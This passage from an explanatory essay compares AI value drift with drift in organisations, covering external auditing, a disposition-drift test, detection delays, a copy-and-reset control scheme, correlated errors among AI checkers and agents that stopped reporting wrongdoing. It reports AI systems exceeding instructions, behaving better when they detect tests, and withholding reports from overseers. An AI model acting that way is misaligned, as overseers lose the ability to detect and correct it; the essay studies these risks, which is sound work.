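OpenAI chose the testers, paid them and decided what to do about the results, and the news reports mention no outside recheck. That is a poor arrangement by the standards of the Gujarat experiment, but the tests still stopped a product the company wanted to sell. One reason may be that OpenAI itself needed accurate results, since customers would soon notice an agent that exceeded its instructions. Most of the harm from a plant's pollution, by contrast, falls on its neighbours. In-house tests may therefore work best for faults that would also hurt the developer.

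The case also doesn't show how many faulty models have passed. Auditors under Gujarat's old system failed some plants too, and only the engineers' measurements showed how many others should have failed.

### Six companies agree to hire auditors

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The announcement set deadlines for carrying out an accord the companies had signed in September. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce internal controls, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. One purpose of the controls is to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas".

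Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Under the five commitments she lists, each company hires its own auditor, with no random assignment, central fund or rechecks. This is very similar to the old system in Gujarat, except that a plant there could lose its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit.

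The deadlines also come in an awkward order. The companies must hire auditors by 31 December, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place. An auditor who starts promptly may have no agreed standard to apply, and the standards that follow will be the companies' own. In Gujarat, by contrast, the limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre regardless of who measured them. The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by the end of January. That review could serve as a recheck only if the committee orders its own tests rather than just reading the auditor's report.

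The Gujarat reforms would need some changes to work for AI. With six companies and few qualified auditors, random assignment would allow few different pairings. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex fields might need to last more than a year. A few large auditing firms with reputations to protect might be more honest than dozens of small ones, though Duflo and colleagues note that American financial markets had such firms and reports were still unreliable.

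Rechecking an AI model, though, should be easier than rechecking a plant. In Gujarat the engineers typically arrived ten days after the auditor, and a plant's emissions could have changed by then. A stored copy of a model's weights doesn't change, so a second auditor could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same model. That would expose false reporting but not badly chosen tests, so the second auditor should write some new tests too.

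### Measuring a change in disposition

Even an honest auditor needs to know how large a change the tests can detect. In October 2026 Kaplan proposed an instrument for measuring this in what he calls a model's disposition, its stable behavioural tendencies. The instrument has three sets of questions. The first has 30 questions in which the model can seek more resources, access or influence than its task needs. The second has 30 on whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each question in these two sets has six wordings. The third set consists of 35 harmful requests the model ought to refuse.

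Another AI model classifies every answer as aligned or not. The measure of drift is

drift = share of aligned answers after the change − share of aligned answers before it

in percentage points, so a negative number means that the model has become less aligned. When reviewers labelled a sample of answers without seeing the classifier's labels, they agreed with it on 96 per cent of those that took a clear position.

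Kaplan first checked how often the instrument shows a change when there is none. He asked each model all the questions twice, when the true difference had to be zero. For the questions about seeking resources, the instrument wrongly showed a difference in 2 of 40 cases, the 5 per cent expected by chance alone.

He then calculated the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80 per cent of the time. These are some typical results for the two small open models he tested, in percentage points.

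| Model | Seeking resources | Accepting oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

The last column shows that even in the best of these cases, if a model began to comply with 10 per cent more of the harmful requests, the test would miss the change about half of the time. An auditor who reports "no change" should therefore also say how large a change the test could have missed.

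More questions would help, though the cost rises quickly because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. To get from 8 points to 5, an auditor would need

30 × (8 / 5)² ≈ 77 questions

instead of 30. A better classifier would make little difference, since most of the noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question.

Auditors who report only a single safety score can miss a large change in one disposition. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice and combined its results on seven dispositions into one score. That score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the part about seeking resources fell by about 18.

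The other is that reasoning can keep a changed disposition out of a model's answers, as it did with Qwen3.5-9B. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so an auditor who tests only the usual reasoning setting would certify a configuration that some customers don't use.

Kaplan also noticed that harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. After training on correct medical advice alone, Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 points lower than the original model's. He hadn't planned this comparison, and his main results leave the effect out because they use the model trained on correct advice as the baseline, which is the right choice for isolating the effect of bad data. An auditor checking a product for drift should compare it with the version that passed the last audit, so that the result includes the effect of routine training.

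Kaplan has tried the instrument only on drift he produced deliberately, in small models answering questions in a chat. Running the same model on different servers changed some readings by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift in the table. He didn't test a model that hides a change on purpose. Models can sometimes tell they are being tested and may then behave better than usual, just as a plant that knows the date of an inspection can run its filters that day. In Gujarat, plants under both systems knew when the auditor was coming, but not when the engineers were. For AI, Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use.

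### How long a change can last

Suppose an auditor tests a system every 90 days, and each test has a 70 per cent chance of detecting a change that has already happened. If the change arises at a random moment, the next test is 45 days away on average. Some tests miss it, and each miss adds another 90 days. With T for the interval and p for the chance of detection,

average delay = T × (1/p − 1/2) = 90 × (1/0.7 − 1/2) ≈ 84 days

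A system that learns continually and updates every hour would have changed about 2,000 times by then.

| Days between tests | Chance of detection at each test | Average delay | Hourly updates in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70% | 84 days | about 2,000 |
| 90 | 100% | 45 days | about 1,100 |
| 30 | 70% | 28 days | about 670 |
| 1 | 70% | 22 hours | about 22 |

Testing three times as often helps more than making every test perfect. The delay in catching drift matters less for today's leading models, because their weights stay fixed between releases and an auditor can test each version before users get it. But an agent that adds to its memory after every task can already change many times a day, and a test before release doesn't cover what it stores later.

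The calculation assumes that a second test has the same chance of catching what the first one missed. That's reasonable if the miss was bad luck. But if the questions don't cover 30 per cent of changes, the auditor will find the other 70 per cent after 45 days on average and never find the uncovered ones, however often they repeat the test. Adding new questions would help more than repeating the old ones.

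No outside auditor could visit every day, so frequent testing would have to be automatic, with the auditor checking the tests. At Kaplan's 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a test after every hourly update would raise about 1.2 false alarms a day for each disposition, and staff might learn to ignore them. If developers demand stronger evidence before an alarm sounds, the tests will miss more real changes.

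Slow drift is even harder to catch. If each update makes a model half a point worse, a test that compares it only with the version from an hour earlier will almost never detect anything, even after the total decline has reached 20 points. NASA's reviews of the O-rings had the same weakness. Comparing the model with a fixed baseline avoids this problem, as long as nobody moves the baseline each time the model passes.

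Once an auditor finds a change, stored versions can help date it. If the developer has kept all 2,000, the auditor can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With reliable tests, that takes about 11 rounds. The auditor then knows which weeks of the system's work to check. The developer can restore the last good version, though that won't undo what the system did for users in the meantime.

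## Where does the comparison break down?

Several differences should make an AI system easier to keep on course than an organisation. For example, a developer can restore an earlier version of the system. Other differences make it harder, and the effect of two is unclear.

| Difference | Which way it cuts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can store, copy and restore a model exactly. | Easier for AI | An unchanged version is always available for comparison or replacement. |
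| Testers can run the same case many times. | Easier for AI | They can change one thing at a time and see what it does. |
| Researchers can read part of a model's internal activity. | Easier for AI, as far as the methods work | A change may be visible before it affects conduct. |
| Copies share their faults. | Harder for AI | A second copy may miss whatever the first one missed. |
| One update changes every copy. | Mostly harder for AI | A bad change spreads at once, though so does a repair. |
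| There may be no member who objects, resigns or informs outsiders. | Harder for AI | Organisations often learn of drift from such people. |
| A model may have no stable purpose. | Unclear | There may be nothing for it to drift from. |
| An organisation may not be an agent at all. | Unclear | Its drift may be a change in who has power inside it. |

### A scheme built on copies

*AGI and Lock-in* contains the fullest plan for using the first three differences to keep an institution's goal fixed, even if some of the AI systems that run it change theirs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the systems are about as capable as people and start out with the right goal.

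People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new ideas. Developers might build AI systems that are unaffected by hunger, age or social pressure, but any system that acts in the world has to keep learning. If its values are spread across many habits of thought, as people's seem to be, learning could shift them. One scheme for limiting such shifts therefore gives most control to the systems that have learned least since their last test.

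1. The institution tests a version of the system thoroughly, stores it, and often resets working copies to it. A copy then has little time to stray, and testers only have to check its response to short stretches of input.
2. Some work, such as research, needs a lot of accumulated context. The institution lets a copy go on learning, but other copies that have spent much less time on the subject must approve each new idea or design. They may not follow all of the work, but they can block anything catastrophic.
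3. A central group of judges decides what the goal means in unfamiliar cases. Supervisors then don't need their own interpretation. They check whether a worker knows roughly what the judges would say, and whether it tries to act accordingly.
4. Testers keep putting workers through simulated situations, especially dangerous ones, and inspect their internal activity where they can. What a worker has read could also corrupt the testers. If a few of them suspect this, they raise the alarm and the institution resets everyone involved.

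Organisations have versions of the last three steps, such as head offices, courts and fire drills, but they have nothing like the first, which the others depend on. A supervising copy is trustworthy because it came out of storage recently. In a company, supervisors have usually been there longer than the people they supervise, so they have had more time to drift.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of their claim that stored information can last, and nobody has tried the scheme. They also imagine an institution without serious rivals, which could use slow and expensive methods, whereas today's developers compete with one another. A company that paid for several supervisors per worker, and regularly threw away what the worker had learned, would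 sell a less capable agent at a higher price.

Step 4 also has a gap, because testers can't simulate every situation. A system might misbehave only when it recognises a situation that testers could not have simulated. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system in such situations, or reading its intentions from its internal activity. They admit that it is uncertain how well anyone will be able to read future systems.

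### What resets cannot do

Computers are good at protecting stored data. If a machine keeps three copies of a bit, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Better methods can keep a model's weights intact practically for ever. But these methods guard only against accidental errors in storage and calculation. An agent that reads a persuasive document and changes its priorities may have processed every bit correctly, in which case error correction would not detect the change.

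Resetting the agent would undo the change, but would also make the agent less competent until it caught up. Suppose an agent needs two hours to catch up on a project after each reset. It loses a twelfth of its time if the operator resets it once a day, and half if the operator does so every four hours. Resets therefore offer the least protection for work that most needs long experience. That work also depends on supervisors who understand it less well than the agent does.

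The scheme would also preserve a cruel goal as faithfully as a kind one. Human regimes at least have to find successors. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Even if Sandberg is right and succession matters less than Caplan thought, an institution run from stored copies would lose that source of change.

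Finnveden and colleagues see more merit in an institution that resists every change except those made through an approved route, such as a vote or moral reflection. Such an institution might need much of the same machinery, but it would differ in who may replace the stored version. Founders face the same problem when they decide who can amend a charter.

Resetting a mind may also be wrong in itself. Finnveden and colleagues say that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. They leave the issue open, partly because minds so different from ours might not be harmed by the same things. If resets did harm AI systems, only a scrupulous institution would feel bound to stop using them.

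### Three checkers with one blind spot

Copies are cheap supervisors, but they may all have the same weaknesses. Suppose that a checker misses 10 per cent of faults. If three checkers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss a given fault is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 faults, one gets past all three. If the checkers are identical and react identically, all three may miss the same 100 faults, and the second and third add nothing except cost.

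Real models fall between these cases, even when they come from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong about 2 per cent of the time, but it was wrong nearly 7 per cent of the time, hardly better than one model alone. When one model made a mistake, another made it too in 64 per cent of cases.

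A standard formula converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three models, ρ was 0.56, which gives an effective number of 1.4. If further judges were correlated to the same degree, adding more could not raise the effective number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

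People also share blind spots, though apparently fewer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of questions about short texts. The models had between 2.2 and 2.5 effective votes, while human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. If the models all read a sentence differently from most people, that counted as a shared error.

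The overlap may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. Training the same base model twice from different random seeds does little to reduce the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues trained two judges this way, the judges' errors were more alike than those of different models were on average.

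Mixing strong and weak models works better, up to a point. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But small models make more mistakes. On these questions the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did slightly better than those three.

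How well copies of an AI system can detect drift in one another depends largely on where the drift came from. If one copy changes while working, a fresh copy doesn't share the change and has a fair chance of noticing it, so copies suit the second step of the scheme. If the fault was already in the stored version, or arrived with a training update, every copy has it, and the copies may agree with one another and be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when shared errors are consistent with one another, a checker has no contradiction to find. An organisation has some protection against this because it keeps recruiting people who trained elsewhere.

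Copies of an AI model also change together. Microfinance took years to become commercial, and critics could object while many lenders still worked in the old way. A developer can replace the model behind millions of conversations in a day, leaving no unchanged version in use for comparison unless the developer has kept one. Fixes spread just as quickly, whereas a company has to retrain its staff office by office. Speed is therefore most dangerous when a change is hard to notice or its effects can't be undone.

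### Who would object?

The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a declining organisation can leave, or stay and complain. Managers can learn from either response that something is wrong. Employees can also inform a regulator or a newspaper. A model can't leave for a competitor, and it can inform outsiders only if its training disposes it to do so and its operator has given it the means.

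In a large organisation, even a rare willingness to speak up is a strong safeguard. Suppose 100 employees know about some wrongdoing, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

If 100 copies of a model all decide the same way, the chance stays at 5 per cent. The real gap between employees and copies is smaller, because employees take cues from one another and fear the same boss, and copies in different roles see different information.

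*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents, made up of a chief executive and up to eight specialists, that all ran on the same weights. In training, each agent was rewarded for the whole team's result. The agents almost always refused to do harm in safety tests. None joined a cyberattack, and at every stage of training at least 99 per cent of the simulated engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But as training went on, the agents became less likely to report a takeover attempt or a cyberattack to their human overseers. In a third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered.

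During the same training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent, while the agents told outsiders less. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but they didn't test this. The agents had not come to accept the harmful acts, so this isn't a clear case of value drift, but the decline in reporting does remove a safeguard against drift. If an engineer refuses to sign a report and tells nobody, the manager can look for another engineer.

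Sometimes an agent doesn't express its disagreement even to its colleagues. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied small models that abandoned their answer when most of their group gave a different one. Their internal activity still represented the fact their original answer depended on. Nobody can inspect a silent employee's mind like this, so inspection might partly make up for the lack of an open objector. But the researchers caution that a model that represents a fact doesn't necessarily believe it. When a coordinator ordered the agents to state the other answer, the internal signal of that fact became much weaker or vanished, so inspection may fail when an agent is under orders.

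Resets could make this worse. One of the models gave in on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89 per cent when it could not. The result is exploratory, but it suggests that an agent may be easier to talk out of a position when it has no record of having held it.

Developers can try to train AI systems to object. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" needed for such a seizure, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Another passage, quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, describes Claude as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation". This covers only open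 refusal, while a dissenting employee has other options too.

Refusal by copies of an AI system could be stronger than refusal by people. A general whose soldier won't fire can ask another soldier, but every copy will refuse if the training has worked. However, perhaps no copy will refuse if the training has failed.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues for going further and letting artificial agents report wrongdoing. It says that developers would first have to build agents that can recognise a breach of norms, because current machines are designed to be blind to whether their work is illegal or unethical. That claim seems too strong, since the agents in the experiment by Zarov and colleagues recognised a doctored report. The paper is more persuasive on the legal risks. Nobody has settled who would be liable for a false accusation, and a model that wrongly reported one task in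 100,000 would make ten false accusations per million tasks.

### Is there anything there to drift?

Calling a change "drift" suggests that whatever changed began with a purpose of its own. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert and March, 1963) treats a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. Outsiders call the terms of their continuing bargain the firm's goals. On this view, a microlender drifts when shareholders gain bargaining power over field staff, even if nobody has changed their mind.

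The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups really are agents. They relied partly on a puzzle about voting. Suppose a charity's three directors agree to open a clinic only if people need it and the charity can afford it.

| | Do people need it? | Can the charity afford it? | Open the clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
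| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the board accepts each of the two reasons for opening the clinic, but a majority also votes against opening it. To be consistent, the board has to overrule a majority on at least one of these questions, for instance by opening a clinic that two of its three directors oppose. List and Pettit concluded that if a group reliably keeps its views consistent in this way, its attitudes can't be inferred from those of its members.

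Researchers also disagree about whether a model has a single underlying purpose. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, and that a different context can bring out a different one. If so, the model may have no single purpose. On the other side, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes for *Utility Engineering* (2025), and found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking more closely. But consistent answers to a questionnaire may not govern what a model does during a long task. In the stock-market experiments, models with the same weights kept to their goal or abandoned it depending on the record they took over.

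Researchers can study drift without settling either dispute. Finnveden and colleagues count a system as having a goal if it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving that goal, whatever goes on inside the system. By this definition, a coalition or a character can have a goal and later lose it.

The disputes matter more when choosing remedies. If a firm's purpose is a bargain, protecting it means giving its supporters more bargaining power, as the founders of Ben & Jerry's tried to do. As far as anyone knows, a model has no such supporters inside it. If its purpose belongs to a character, developers have to make that character harder to dislodge, and they can learn little about how to do that from company law.

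### Firms as a test bed

Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, think companies are a useful test bed despite the differences. A company relies on employees whose motives its managers can't fully see, and some AI designs rely on components that are equally opaque. An employee who destroys documentation to become irreplaceable resembles a component that pursues an aim of its own. On this view, a good plan for aligning such a system should contain a plan for running a company that keeps to its purpose, and there is reason to doubt the plan if nobody can say how it would work in a company.

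A plan might rely on a senior supervisor to stop teams from chasing a misleading measure such as clicks. In a company, this supervisor might be an executive who owns 1 per cent of the shares. If her work makes the company 1 per cent more valuable, she gains 0.01 per cent of its original value. If she instead uses office politics to take over a rival's 1 per cent stake, and destroys 1 per cent of the company's value in the process, she gains 0.98 per cent, almost a hundred times as much. The plan therefore also needs someone to supervise her.

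Sceptics object that many AI designs have no corporate counterpart. For example, it is hard to say how many employees would correspond to a system that stops once it reaches a target and loses reward for any side effects, or how a company would arrange them. Two networks that differ only in a technical detail may also behave differently, in which case an organisation chart that corresponds to both must be wrong about at least one. Sceptics also worry that people who picture an AI system as a group of humans will expect human failings such as boredom and overlook failings that only machines have. Defenders reply that they apply the comparison only to systems built from opaque parts.

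That narrower claim is reasonable, and it fits teams of AI agents best. Even there, the comparison with companies can make a safeguard look worse or better than it is. Finnveden and colleagues' scheme would fail in any company because human employees can't be reset, but this is no evidence against using it for AI. It is more dangerous to trust a safeguard that works in companies only because somebody would resign or call a journalist, since it might fail in a team of identical agents. Executive greed may not carry over either, because an AI supervisor owns no shares, though training could give it something else to protect.

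In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) compare a for-profit company with a system of language-model agents. They match management with the users or providers who set the agents' goals, contracts with reward functions, and directors with the platform's creators. They think that research on organisations can make agents more reliable, but that developers have to adapt it. Agents have no human upbringing, don't always keep to their roles in long conversations, and can share one long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent among people.

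They also propose a way to decide whether a borrowed principle helps:

average of R with the principle > average of R with a baseline

R measures the system's performance over a set of tasks. Comparing R is more useful than arguing about resemblance, because a researcher can run the same agents under both arrangements. But performance is the wrong measure for drift. When Shen and colleagues compared teams with single agents, the teams were often better at business and worse at ethics, so a principle could pass this test while leading agents away from their purpose. Researchers would need a separate measure of how well the agents kept to that purpose.

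### An institution inside the machine

In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) proposes applying economics inside a single AI system. Chai compares today's methods, in which developers score a model's outputs and correct it, to a city that has no property rights and needs a policeman at every transaction. In a better-designed city, most people behave well because the rules make good behaviour serve their interests better than bad behaviour.

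The proposed system has separate modules for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. If the exploration module makes up a plausible answer, the knowledge module detects that it conflicts with stored facts, and the rules module adds a penalty. The exploration module has fewer resources next time, so inventing answers becomes harder than working them out.

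People would still decide which modules exist, set how strongly each one restrains the others, and watch the balance between them. If the rules module's share of resources fell almost to nothing and stayed there, for instance, the system would be losing its capacity for restraint. Watching the balance would let people look for drift without judging every answer.

The proposal is purely conceptual, and an ordinary language model isn't divided into modules like these. Its example also works only if the knowledge module has the right facts. If that module shares the mistake, the penalty falls on the correct answer. Competition penalises modules only for harming one another, so a lie that deceives a user but causes no trouble inside the system would go unpunished.

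Chai also concedes that the modules might settle on bland answers that avoid penalties, that designers would build in their own biases, and that somebody would still have to decide which values to enforce. Chai therefore aims for a system that people can correct rather than a perfect one. Its internal balance should be visible, drift should produce a signal, and the system should respond when people adjust it.

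The requirement for a signal is the hardest to meet. If all the modules learned from the same flawed data and changed in the same direction, their shares could stay the same, and people watching the balance would see nothing wrong.
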